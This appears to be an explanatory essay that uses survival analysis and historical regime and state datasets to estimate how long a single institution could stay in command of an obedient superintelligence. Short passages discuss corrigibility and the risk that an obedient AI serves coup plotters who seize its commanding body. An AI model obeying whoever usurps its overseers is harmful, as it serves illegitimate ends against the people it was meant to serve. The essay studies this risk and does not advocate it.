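# How long ruling institutions last, and what this implies for centuries of command over a superintelligence

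## The question and the basic tools for measuring lifespans

Ruling institutions are the bodies and rules through which some people govern others, such as states, dynasties, constitutions and councils. Most of those in the historical record have ended, and historians can often date both their start and their end. Researchers use these dates to estimate how long institutions of a given kind tend to last, much as actuaries estimate life expectancy from records of births and deaths. Founders' own forecasts are a poor substitute for these records. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make institutions close to permanent, gives the example of Hitler's attempt at a "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years.

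Such lifespans matter for AI because one plan for controlling it depends on a single institution staying in charge for a very long time.

### The plan under judgement

Under this plan, developers build a superintelligence, meaning an AI whose cognitive abilities vastly exceed those of all humans, and design it to obey orders. One human institution, called the commanding institution, then gives it orders for centuries. This might be an international council, a single state, a ruling family or a company's board.

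*Beren's essay on obedience and alignment* sets out the design choice behind the plan. Some people want an AI that embodies ethical values and principles, while others want one that only carries out human instructions and does not refuse them. The plan takes the second approach. In *What Success Might Look Like*, a short piece of fiction about a similar arrangement, the chief executive of an AI company wakes up, orders breakfast and asks a copy of the company's superintelligence how the research is going. The copy's job is to carry out her plans, but she cannot follow the details of what her company is doing.

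Nobody yet knows whether developers can build an obedient superintelligence. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals, despite incentives to resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a system capable enough to resist correction can be corrigible. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) also points out that literal obedience can be unsafe when the humans' preferences are incomplete or conflicting, or when they are spread across an institution whose members want different things. To isolate the question of how long institutions last, it helps to assume that the superintelligence never disobeys.

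The lifespan of the commanding institution still matters, because an obedient machine has no standard of conduct apart from its orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses the usual definition of an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its designers or users want, and argues that a fully aligned system will therefore pursue bad outcomes if those people have thoughtless or malicious goals. Suppose a well-designed council commands the machine for eighty years and then loses power in a coup. Even if the machine works as designed, it will obey the plotters if it obeys whoever holds the council's offices. If it obeys only the original council, it will have no commander once that council is gone.

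NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, explains that when a system needs every one of its independent components to work, its chance of surviving is the product of the components' chances. If a machine has a 99% chance of staying obedient for three centuries and the institution commanding it has a 10% chance of lasting that long, the whole arrangement has a 9.9% chance. Making the machine perfectly obedient raises that to 10%. A defender of the plan can fairly object to the assumption of independence, since a superintelligence might protect the institution that commands it. Forethought makes a similar argument, that advanced AI would remove many of the causes that brought down past governments.

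An institution can also end without catastrophe. The next commander may be worse or better, or may decide to stop giving orders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts disaster from concentrated power has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, even when the technology behaves as its operators intend. A lifespan estimate gives only the chance that the people the plan relies on will still be giving orders in a given year.

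### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. Those cases are called the reference class. If 30 of 100 past councils lasted a century, the base rate of lasting a century is 30%.

Forecasters of large projects do this routinely and call it reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread, without trying to predict the particular events that will affect it. This is the "outside view", while an "inside view" is built from the details of the plan. The outside view is meant to correct planners' optimism. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues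 that it is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when both views are applied with equal skill. The paper also notes that the outside view can miss extreme outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find when a project depends on new technology. Both weaknesses are relevant to forecasts about a superintelligence.

Choosing the class is a problem even without new technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with one man's chance of living to 80. He is also a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs between most such groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it also applies to institutions that command a superintelligence. A council of states in that position, for example, is an international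 organisation, a holder of supreme power and a newly founded body, and each description leads to a different set of records.

The narrowest class is also empty, because no institution has ever commanded a superintelligence. It is more workable to treat observed frequencies as evidence about a probability than as the probability itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours this position. The strictest view equates the two, so a coin that is never tossed would have no defined probability of landing heads, and the commanding institution would have no defined probability of lasting. Few people would accept that about the coin. If frequencies are evidence, a base rate serves as a starting estimate, and anyone who departs from it needs a reason.

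### A survival curve from ten invented institutions

Lifespans are hard to average when some institutions still exist at the end of the data, because nobody knows how long they will last. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a study, and they developed a set of methods called survival analysis to handle it. Engineers use the same methods on machine parts.

Suppose a historian has records of the ten institutions below. All ten are invented. Seven have ended and three are still standing.

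| Institution | Age at its end, or when the data close (years) | Status | Number under observation just before | S(t) just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | ended | 10 | 0.90 |
| B | 20 | ended | 9 | 0.80 |
| C | 30 | ended | 8 | 0.70 |
| D | 50 | ended | 7 | 0.60 |
| E | 60 | standing | 6 | 0.60 |
| F | 80 | ended | 5 | 0.48 |
| G | 120 | ended | 4 | 0.36 |
| H | 150 | standing | 3 | 0.36 |
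| I | 200 | ended | 2 | 0.18 |
| J | 300 | standing | 1 | 0.18 |

The last column is the survival curve, S(t), which is the estimated share of institutions that survive past age t. It is calculated with the Kaplan–Meier method, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains for cancer researchers. The curve starts at 1. Each time an institution ends, the historian multiplies the current value by the share of institutions under observation that survived past that age. When A ends, nine of ten remain, so S(10) = 0.90. When B ends, eight of nine remain, so the curve falls to 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80.

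The method is useful because it can handle institutions like E, which is 60 years old and still standing. E's lifespan is censored, meaning that the historian has observed only part of it. E counts among the survivors up to age 60 and then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve. When F ends at 80, five institutions are under observation and four last beyond that age, so the curve drops to 0.60 × 4/5 = 0.48.

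The half-life is the median lifespan, the age by which half of the institutions have ended. Here the curve first falls below 0.5 at age 80, so the half-life is 80 years.

Dropping E, H and J because their lifespans are unknown would lower the estimated half-life from 80 years to 50, the median of the remaining seven lifespans (10, 20, 30, 50, 80, 120 and 200 years). The estimate falls because this method excludes institutions precisely for having survived. Entering the three at their current ages, as if they had ended on the day the data closed, gives a median of 70. That is closer but still too low because, as Clark and colleagues note, a censored time always understates the true one.

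The correction assumes that censoring carries no information about what happens next. An institution that drops out of the data at age 60 should be as likely to end soon afterwards as one of the same age that stays in. This condition usually holds when the data end at a fixed date, but not when records break off because a state was already falling apart. Founding dates can also be missing, and the ordinary form of Kaplan–Meier does not handle that.

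There is also reason to doubt the right-hand end of the curve. It drops from 0.36 to 0.18 because one institution ended when only two were still under observation. Anyone planning for centuries needs this part of the curve, which is based on the fewest cases.

### The hazard rate and the constant-hazard formula

The survival curve shows the share of institutions that still exist at each age. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance that an institution ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which applies to the present moment and may change in the next. If 200 institutions reach age 50 and 4 of them end within the year, the hazard rate at that age is 2% per year.

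The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, a yearly risk that does not depend on age. Lifespans then follow an exponential distribution, the only distribution with this property:

S(t) = exp(-t/m)

Here m is the mean lifespan, and the hazard rate is 1/m. The half-life, or median lifespan, is the time t at which S(t) equals one half. At that point t/m equals ln 2, about 0.69, so the half-life is 0.69m. If the mean is 100 years, the half-life is 69 years. The mean is larger because a few very long lives raise it, and only 37% of institutions last that long. Clark and colleagues write that survival studies rarely use the mean because survival data are skewed in this way.

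With a constant hazard, the estimate of m is the total years of observation, including those of institutions still standing, divided by the number of endings. The ten invented institutions were observed for a total of 1,020 years and produced seven endings, so m is about 146 years and the hazard rate is about 0.7% per year. Leaving out the three survivors would reduce the total to 510 years and halve the estimate of m to 73 years. If the 146-year figure is right, a new institution of this kind has a 50% chance of lasting 100 years, a 13% chance of lasting 300 and a 3% chance of lasting 500.

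Seven endings are too few for a precise estimate, though. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the table is compatible with a true mean anywhere from about 70 to about 360 years. Adding more institutions helps only if some of them end, because precision depends on the number of failures. According to the NIST handbook, a test in which 5 out of 10 parts fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do. The handbook calls this a paradox because the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to prove that it is reliable. Long-lived institutions present the same problem because there are few endings to count.

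A constant hazard also means that an institution's age doesn't affect its chance of surviving. One that has stood for 300 years is as likely to last another century as one founded yesterday.

### When the risk changes with age

Many things do not behave like that. NIST describes a pattern in manufactured parts that engineers call the bathtub curve. The hazard rate is high at first, while defective units fail, then stays level for most of the product's life and finally climbs as the parts wear out. The exponential formula fits the level stretch. For a risk that rises or falls throughout, the usual choice is the Weibull distribution:

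S(t) = exp(-(t/L)^k)

The scale L is the age in years by which 63% of institutions have ended, and the shape k determines how the hazard rate changes with age. The hazard rate at age t is (k/L)(t/L)^(k-1). When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls with age, so old institutions are safer than young ones. When k is 1, the formula reduces to the exponential one, with L equal to the mean. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with age and institutions wear out. In the medical examples Clark and colleagues give, the hazard rate falls for patients recovering from surgery, stays constant for healthy people and rises for leukaemia patients.

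The choice of k makes a modest difference over a few decades but can determine the answer over centuries. The table below compares three groups of institutions that share a half-life of 100 years and differ only in k.

| | k = 0.5 (risk falls with age) | k = 1 (constant) | k = 2 (risk rises with age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting 50 years | 61% | 71% | 84% |
| Chance of lasting 300 years | 30% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
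| Chance of lasting 500 years | 21% | 3% | about 3 in 100 million |
| Chance that a 100-year-old institution lasts another 100 | 75% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Mean lifespan | 416 years | 144 years | 106 years |

A half-life alone is therefore not enough to judge a plan for centuries of command. The invented institutions show how hard it can be to estimate k. Their hazard rate is about 1% per year up to age 50 and about 0.5% after it. This apparent fall in risk could easily be chance, because the two rates are based on only four and three endings.

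Even a firmly established k below 1 does not necessarily mean that individual institutions become safer as they age. Suppose half the institutions in a group are fragile, with a constant hazard of 2% per year, and half are sturdy, with a constant hazard of 0.2%. The group's average hazard starts at 1.1%. After a century, most of the fragile institutions are gone, and the average among the survivors is under 0.5%, though each survivor's own hazard has not changed. A newly founded commanding institution would start at age zero, and we would not know which half it belonged to.

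## Deciding what counts as the institution and as its end

Each of the ten invented institutions had one start date and at most one end date. Real institutions are harder to date. A country can lose its president, its constitution and its ruling party in three different decades while keeping its name and borders, so a researcher first has to decide what to time.

Studies of political survival use several units of analysis. A state is a government with control over a territory and its people. A dynasty is a family that hands power down among its members. A regime is the set of formal and informal rules that determine who can lead a country and who chooses the leader, and a constitution is the basic law that contains some of those rules. A ruling body is a particular council, assembly or board, and a leader is one person in office.

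How stable the post-war decades look depends on whether we count states or regimes. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but Fazal (2008), in *State Death*, notes that states have rarely disappeared since 1945. Regimes have changed more often. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, and the median one lasted 14 years.

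### Iran since 1925

One country's history can produce several different lifespans, as Iran's does. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy there in December 1925, and the country has had no democratic period since. Political scientists call such an unbroken run an autocratic spell, and Iran's is now about 101 years old.

Geddes and colleagues divide the spell into two regimes, split by Iran's 1979 revolution. They ask who belongs to the leadership group, the few people who actually make the most important decisions. Under the monarchy, the shah decided on domestic politics, foreign policy and oil with a few advisers he chose himself. After the revolution, clerics and Revolutionary Guard commanders took power and arrested most of the old elite still in the country. Each regime outlasted its first leader because the rules about who could rule stayed the same within each.

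*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) uses almost the same definition and finds five regimes. Its Historical Regimes Data has a break in 1941, when British and Soviet forces invaded, and another in August 1953, when a CIA-backed coup removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. It has two more in 1979, at the shah's flight on 16 January and the declaration of the Islamic Republic on 1 April. In the 75 days between them, a regency council tried to rule in the shah's absence.

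The table below applies each unit to the same 101 years. The last column is the constant-hazard estimate of the mean lifespan.

| Unit | What it contains since December 1925 | Endings | Years per ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Iran | 0 | no estimate |
| Autocratic spell | 1925 to the present | 0 | no estimate |
| Regime, as dated by Geddes and colleagues | 1925–1979; 1979 to the present | 1 | 101 |
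| Dynasty | the Pahlavis, 1925–1979 | 1 | 53 |
| Regime, as dated by Djuve and colleagues | 1925–1941; 1941–1953; 1953–January 1979; January–April 1979; April 1979 to the present | 4 | 25 |
| Leader | two shahs and three supreme leaders | 4 | 25 |

One country is far too small a sample for a real estimate. The two regime datasets stop in 2010 and 2016, so the table assumes that the Islamic Republic has continued since then. The events of 2026 make that assumption somewhat less certain. US and Israeli air strikes killed the second supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him a week later (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*).

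The two research groups agree on what happened in Iran in 1953 but classify it differently. Djuve and colleagues emphasize that Mosaddeq was an elected prime minister with real power, and they consider the shah's personal rule after the coup too different to count as the same regime. The other group counts the shah's monarchy as a single regime throughout. An obedient machine that served "the government of Iran" in August 1953 would have had to choose between the prime minister and the shah.

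Democracy scores can give odder results. Polity, a widely used dataset, rates each country's institutions on a 21-point scale, and one of its variables records a change whenever the score moves by three points or more. Geddes and colleagues point out that this variable would count the Iranian revolution as democratisation, because the country's score rose by several points.

### How much the choice changes the numbers

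The datasets also differ beyond Iran. Over the same countries and years, the first has 487 regimes (280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes), while the Historical Regimes Data has 925, so its average regime must be about half as long. Djuve and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their lower threshold for a "substantial" change of rules. They also count short transitional regimes separately, because merging them into neighbouring regimes would make those regimes seem to last longer than they did.

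Some researchers have used leaders as a stand-in for regimes because the dates are easy to find. In the data that Geddes and colleagues used for comparison, an autocratic leader lasts about seven years on average before being ousted, so this substitution understates how long autocracies last by about half. About half the time, a dictatorship survives the fall of its dictator. Assassins killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in the hope of ending the regime, but Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, quickly took over and the regime continued. The error is smallest for dictatorships built around one man, where leader and regime tend to fall together.

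Using democracy scores leads to the opposite error, overstating how long autocracies last. With a threshold on the Polity scale, an autocracy ends only when the country becomes democratic. The median spell then lasts 28 years, twice as long as the median regime. This method misses every case in which one autocracy replaces another, which is more than half of all autocratic breakdowns. When General Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's civilian president Milton Obote in 1971, power passed to a different ethnic and institutional group, but the country's scores before and after were similar.

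These errors are larger for some types of regime than for others. For monarchies and dominant-party regimes, spells and regimes last about equally long. For military and personalist regimes, the median is 8 years for regimes and 23 years for spells in another widely used dataset. In Bolivia, for example, current or former army officers governed from 1964 to 1979, which looks like one long military government. Geddes and colleagues find three regimes in that period: an alliance of officers and civilian groups until 1969, a junta of senior commanders until 1971, and then the personal rule of Hugo Banzer.

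A twofold difference in half-life is too large to disregard over a century. If the hazard is constant, an institution with a half-life of 14 years has a 0.7% chance of lasting 100 years, while one with a half-life of 28 years has an 8% chance, about twelve times as high.

The choice of dataset has much less effect on explanations of why regimes fall than on estimates of how long they last. Djuve and colleagues ran the same statistical model on both datasets for the years 1946 to 2013. In both, the risk of breakdown was higher in poorer countries, after slow economic growth, and under regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features.

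### The events that end a regime

Geddes and colleagues record the end of an autocratic regime in three situations. The first is a competitive election won by someone other than the incumbent or an ally, provided the winner is allowed to take office. The second is a forcible removal, such as a coup, uprising or invasion, that brings in a government with different rules for choosing leaders. In the third, the ruling group itself changes the rules so much that different people can lead or decide policy. They record a coup as only a change of leader if one general replaces another from the same inner circle, but as a new regime if the new general brings in a different group, such as officers of another ethnicity in a country where ethnicity is central to political conflict.

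The Historical Regimes Data covers more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories since 1789, and its coders needed rules for deciding which events end a regime. In a civil war, a government continues for as long as it holds the capital, even if it has lost much of the country. A king's death does not end a hereditary monarchy, but the death of a dictator such as Francisco Franco can end a regime that depended on him. Giving the vote to a large new share of the population counts as a regime change if elections really decide who governs, but lowering the voting age from 20 to 18 is too small a change to count.

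Under that last rule, Djuve and colleagues date one British regime from the Act of Settlement of 1701 to the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. Parliament and the monarchy carried on after 1832, and many people would call the change an improvement. By the same rule, a council in command of a superintelligence would "end" if it admitted a large new group of voters. Some of the endings in the data are therefore changes that the council's founders might have welcomed, and a planner who counts every ending as a failure will be too pessimistic.

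Careful readers of the same history also disagree about when and why a regime ended. To test their coding, Djuve and colleagues had a second person code six Latin American countries, most of which they expected to be hard. The second coder found the same end date and cause for 39 of 52 regimes, and the same date but a different cause for another five. The two coders agreed on all four regimes in Costa Rica and agreed fully on 16 of 22 in Bolivia, where the second coder missed two coups of the 1930s that the first had found in only one source.

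### Dating states over five thousand years

These regime datasets cover at most two and a quarter centuries, a short record for a plan meant to last several. The longest record is *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which gives start and end dates for more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties in about 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources by coercion from the population of a territory and impose rules on it. Most of the entries come from Rein Taagepera's surveys of empires, the Seshat historical database, an encyclopedia of empires and the Correlates of War Project's list of modern states.

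The versions of MOROS have different rules for what ends a state. CSER, a centre at the University of Cambridge that studies catastrophic risks, calls the larger version "maximalist". This version uses the dates that historians customarily give. Kemp acknowledges that this approach is weak because experts in different fields mean different things by the end of a state and often do not define it. A customary date may mark a full collapse of political and economic life, the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another after a coup, or only a change in the form of government, such as Rome's change from republic to empire.

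The "minimalist" version treats every state as ending when it loses its independence for more than 25 years, roughly a generation. Rome's change from republic to empire would not end the state, since Rome remained independent, and neither would a palace coup in China. A short foreign occupation would not end it either. The Allied occupation of Iran began in 1941 and was over by 1946, so the state would have continued, although the Historical Regimes Data treats the occupation as the end of a regime. The stricter rule will usually produce longer lives, but it can shorten a few, since some states lost their independence long before their conventional end dates.

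Each version has a different defect when applied to the plan. Customary dates mix real collapses with changes of leadership. The sovereignty rule is consistent, but it would treat a country as unbroken through any number of coups, as long as the plotters were local. The choice of definition matters less if the answer is the same under all of them, and CSER advises researchers to run their analysis on every version, including a separate set of 59 empires that each covered more than a million square kilometres.

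Kemp also left out 30 cases, either because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were disputed or uncertain by decades. The excluded cases include the Venetian Empire, the Papal States, the Teutonic Order, the Republic of Pisa, the Maya and the Indus Valley Civilisation. MOROS also omits city-states. These choices are reasonable for a study of territorial states, but they exclude cases relevant to this question. Venice, the papacy and the Teutonic Order all had leaders elected by a limited group, so in that respect they resemble an international council more than a hereditary empire does. Anyone who wants to learn from them has to study them separately.

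### States missing from the record

A lifespan estimate also depends on which institutions appear in the historical record. A state that lasted four centuries probably left chronicles, coins and treaties, but one that lasted four years may have left none.

Suppose that states face a constant hazard of 2% per year, so that they last 50 years on average and have a half-life of about 35 years. Suppose also that historians know nothing of those that ended before age 20. A third of all states then disappear from the sample, and the rest have an average lifespan of 70 years and a half-life of about 55. In the surviving records, no state ends in its first 20 years and the risk then jumps to 2% per year, so states seem to become more fragile with age even though their true risk never changed. Missing records of this kind could contribute to the pattern in *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer,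 van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which reports that the risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries in hundreds of premodern states.

Modern records have the same problem, partly because researchers set entry requirements. Our World in Data's *Sovereign state* explains that the Correlates of War Project counts a country before 1920 only if it had at least 500,000 people and diplomatic recognition from both France and the United Kingdom. Recognition takes time, so a state that collapsed quickly had less chance of qualifying. A companion entry of the same name describes a dataset with a threshold of 10,000 people, which includes many states that are otherwise missing. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, notes that a book by the political scientist Lemke also includes groups that have controlled territory without recognition since 1810. Somaliland is one example.

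Even regime data once omitted short-lived cases. Geddes's 1999 classification left out every period of autocracy that lasted less than three years, though the later dataset restored many of them. Djuve and colleagues warn that they may have missed some changes of regime in the early decades of their data, because sources for some smaller countries are thin. Comparing old and recent institutions can therefore make the old ones look more durable than they were, because recent changes are better documented.

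Memory adds a second bias. People who discuss durable institutions tend to mention Rome, Venice or the papacy, which are well known because they lasted. This is like estimating human life expectancy from a list of famous centenarians. A milder form of the error affects any sample of institutions that existed on a particular date, such as the countries on the map of 1816, because long-lived states are more likely to be included. If states face the same risk of ending every year, last 50 years on average, and appear at a steady rate, the states on a map from a random year will last 100 years on average from founding to end.

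Both biases make lifespans look too long. MOROS's omission of Venice and the Papal States has the opposite effect, because both had long histories. However, another of Kemp's criteria requires that a state's authority not depend on its ruler's charisma, which would tend to exclude realms that fell apart when their founder died. An institution that commanded a superintelligence and was built around one admired founder would belong with those realms. Researchers cannot calculate the net effect, but most of the known gaps leave out short-lived institutions, so the recorded lifespans are more likely to be too high than too low.

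### Three questions for the commanding institution

To judge the plan, it helps to split the question of whether the institution has ended into three: whether the body still exists, whether it still gives the orders, and whether it still serves its founding purpose. The plan needs all three to be true, so its chance of success over any period can be no higher than the chance of the least likely one.

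For the first question, the unit to track depends on who is in command. If it is a national government, the unit is the state, and the 25-year sovereignty rule is a suitable test of survival. If it is a family, the unit is the dynasty. If it is a council or a company's board, the unit is the ruling body itself, and the nearest large set of evidence is the record of constitutions, since such a body also depends on a founding document for its existence. The first question is the easiest of the three to pass, because plotters who seize a council can keep its name, seal and building.

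Whether the body still gives the orders is a question about the regime. When official and actual rules diverge, both research groups go by the actual ones, because many dictatorships keep elections and parliaments for show. In Iran, for example, the office of supreme leader survived the killing of Ali Khamenei in 2026 and was filled within a week. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported in July that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been making decisions since the killing, and that it was unclear what power the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had. By December, Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, judged that he was consolidating power and that hardliners closer to him were on the rise.

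Historians can wait several years to decide whether such a succession began a new regime, but an obedient superintelligence would have to decide on the day an order arrived. In March 2026 it would have had to choose between the man who held the office and the people who seemed to be running the country. If a plan identifies the commander only by title, the superintelligence has to make that choice itself.

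No dataset of lifespans answers the third question. In the Historical Regimes Data, the People's Republic of China is a single regime from 1949 to the end of the data, although in that time its rulers abolished most private business and later brought it back. The rules about who governs stayed much the same while the policies changed almost completely. To study purpose, a historian has to follow an individual ruling body, rather than a regime, through its whole life and compare what it did with what its founders wrote. This work is slow and covers few cases, including institutions that kept their name but lost their power. In records of leaders, autocratic leaders last seven years on average. At that rate, a body that commands for 300 years will have more than forty heads in succession, and any of them may read the founding purpose differently from their predecessor.

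## How long states and empires have lasted

Most researchers who have analysed the five-thousand-year record of states and empires put the average lifespan at 200 to 350 years. Researchers disagree about whether a state becomes more likely to fall as it ages.

### Average lifespans

Samuel Arbesman's 2011 statistical paper *The Life-Spans of Empires* covers 41 empires from Rein Taagepera's surveys. The empires date from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, and Arbesman found that they lasted 220 years on average. In the full list, reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, the median is only 130 years, and the range is from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia to 1,000 for Elam, in what is now Iran.

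*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from a database that other researchers had built to study how empires affect trade. An empire here is any polity that enforces its laws on at least one subordinate polity. The mean lifespan is 298 years and the median is 210. Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of south India each lasted around 2,000 years, and without them the mean falls to 277. At the other end, the Third Reich and the First Mexican Empire lasted only a few years.

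Three other works give comparable figures. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp 2025), a history of societal collapse, gives average lifespans for states in general and for the largest empires. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about how long alien civilisations might last, fits a curve to the lifespans of a list of past human civilisations, which it describes as unrepresentative and biased. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a chapter in the 2024 book *More People, Fewer States*, measures how long empires stay at or above half their maximum size.

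| Source | Cases | Typical lifespan (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires up to 600 CE | 220 |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires, ancient and modern | 298 |
| Kemp | states in general | 326 |
| Kemp | empires of more than a million square kilometres | 155 |
| *Contact Inequality* | past civilisations | 336 |
| *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* | the largest empires, at half their maximum size | 180 |
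| *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* | the same, with lesser major states added | 100 |

Much of the spread comes from different choices of start and end dates. Arbesman's list dates each empire from its "adulthood" instead of its foundation. It lists Rome as lasting 400 years from the year 0, and the Byzantine Empire as lasting 350 years from 395. In Ciliberti's data, each lasted just over a millennium. The lower figures seem to count only an empire's years as a great power, while the higher ones also include its rise and decline.

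The lower figures may be more relevant to the plan. By the 1440s the Byzantine Empire still had an emperor and a capital but little else. A council that had declined that far would still exist, but it might have lost control of the machine long before.

Empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average, less than half the average for all states. This is surprising, because conquering that much land usually takes time, so short-lived states are less likely to reach that size. However, *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* reports the opposite ranking, with the largest empires outlasting smaller ones. The two works measure different things, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but neither ranking deserves much weight. Neither gives any reason to expect that an institution with worldwide power would last longer than a kingdom.

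The chapter also finds that empires have grown larger over five millennia without lasting any longer. Discover reports a weak correlation of -0.23 between an empire's date and its duration in Arbesman's data, with more recent empires lasting slightly less time. With 41 cases, this could easily be chance. It could also arise because historians have forgotten many short-lived ancient empires.

### Whether older states are more likely to fall

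Arbesman found that the lifespans of 41 empires roughly follow an exponential distribution, so an empire's age made no difference to its yearly risk of collapse. Ciliberti reached the same conclusion with four times as many cases.

Ciliberti argues that age does not protect an empire, even though an old empire has presumably learned something about surviving, because it competes for the same resources as rivals that learn too. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after a 1973 paper by Leigh Van Valen. A species must keep adapting just to hold its place among competitors that are also adapting.

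Scheffer and colleagues reached a different result from two larger samples, 324 states from the MOROS dataset (2000 BCE to 1800 CE) and 291 polities from the Seshat database. They found that the hazard rate rose steeply with age for about two centuries and then levelled off. They conclude that new states have "some benefit of youth", which fades over roughly the first 200 years (quoted in Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024).

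In this study, 200 years is the age at which a state's yearly risk of ending stops rising. Headlines have often misread it as the average lifespan, which is 326 years for the states in *Goliath's Curse*. One example is *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article in Resource, the magazine of Wageningen University.

The research team tested the result in several ways, two of which Kemp, a member of the team, describes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Dynasties tend not to last as long as other states, often because of succession disputes, so the team removed them, and the rise in risk remained. Where historians disagree about when a state began or ended, the team used both the earliest and the latest credible dates. According to Washington State University's press release about the study, *Aging societies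 more vulnerable to collapse*, the pattern was similar in Europe, the early Americas and China. Scheffer told Resource that a state's constitutional form made very little difference to its chances of survival.

An earlier study, mentioned by Kemp, reached a third conclusion, that the lifespans of 22 Chinese dynasties from 221 BCE to 1912 followed a power law. This means that the hazard rate falls with age and that very long lives are more common than under an exponential distribution. But Chi Xu, another member of Scheffer's team, says in the press release that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years, which does not fit a distribution with a long tail. Twenty-two cases from one country are also too few to outweigh the larger samples. Nobody else in the dispute finds that states become safer as they get older, so a commanding institution could not assume that having survived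 a long time would protect it.

The levelling-off after two centuries doesn't necessarily mean that states stop weakening with age. In people, the risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years for most of adult life, but it also seems to level off at extreme ages. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* found no rapid increase in risk after 105 in any of its study populations. Demographers have several explanations, including "frailty" models, in which the weakest people die first. Their deaths can keep the group's average risk flat even while each survivor grows weaker. The same could be true of states that last more than 200 years.

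### How much the disagreement matters

If the hazard is constant, a newly founded institution is in as much danger in its first century as in any other. If Scheffer and colleagues are right, it starts in its safest period, and surviving the first hundred years would be only weak evidence that it will survive the next hundred.

But the difference in the odds is moderate. The table below compares three hypothetical groups of states that share Ciliberti's mean lifespan of 298 years. In the first group, the yearly risk of ending is constant. In the other two, it rises steadily for 200 years, to either two or five times its starting level, and then stays there.

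| | Constant risk | Risk doubles | Risk rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk at founding | 0.34% | 0.20% | 0.09% |
| Yearly risk from age 200 | 0.34% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| Chance of lasting 50 years | 85% | 90% | 94% |
| Chance of lasting 100 years | 71% | 78% | 84% |
| Chance of lasting 200 years | 51% | 56% | 59% |

Even a fivefold rise changes the chance of lasting 200 years by only eight percentage points. The choice of mean lifespan matters more. With a constant hazard, the chance is 28% if the mean is 155 years and 54% if it is 326.

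The ageing states do better in the table because the comparison holds the mean lifespan fixed. But a planner who estimates risk from young institutions will underestimate the later risk if institutions age. Someone who watched the third group for its first few decades, saw a yearly risk of about 0.1% and assumed it would stay constant would expect a mean lifespan of around a thousand years.

### What the exponential fit can show

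Ciliberti supports the constant-hazard view with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare data with a theoretical curve. The test finds the largest gap, at any age, between the share of empires that had ended by that age and the share that the curve predicts. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the lifespans really followed the curve. By convention, researchers reject the curve when the p-value is below 0.05. Ciliberti's p-value is 0.71, which with 168 empires corresponds to a largest gap of about 5 percentage points.

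An exponential distribution also fits other features of the data well. With a mean of 298 years, it has a standard deviation of 298 years and a median of 207, compared with 310 and 210 in the data. It predicts that about six of the 168 empires would last more than a thousand years, and Ciliberti names five that did.

The paper calls the p-value "strong evidence in support of the exponential model", but correctly acknowledges in a footnote that a high p-value does not prove that the data are exponential. It only means that there is no significant evidence against the model. The curve may be right, or the sample may be too small to show what is wrong with it.

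The ordinary test also requires the researcher to have chosen the curve before looking at the data, but Ciliberti calculated the curve's mean, 298 years, from the same 168 empires. A curve fitted to a sample will lie closer to that sample than the true curve does, so the ordinary p-value is too high. A correction that the statistician Hubert Lilliefors worked out in the 1960s lowers Ciliberti's p-value to roughly 0.5, so the exponential curve still passes comfortably.

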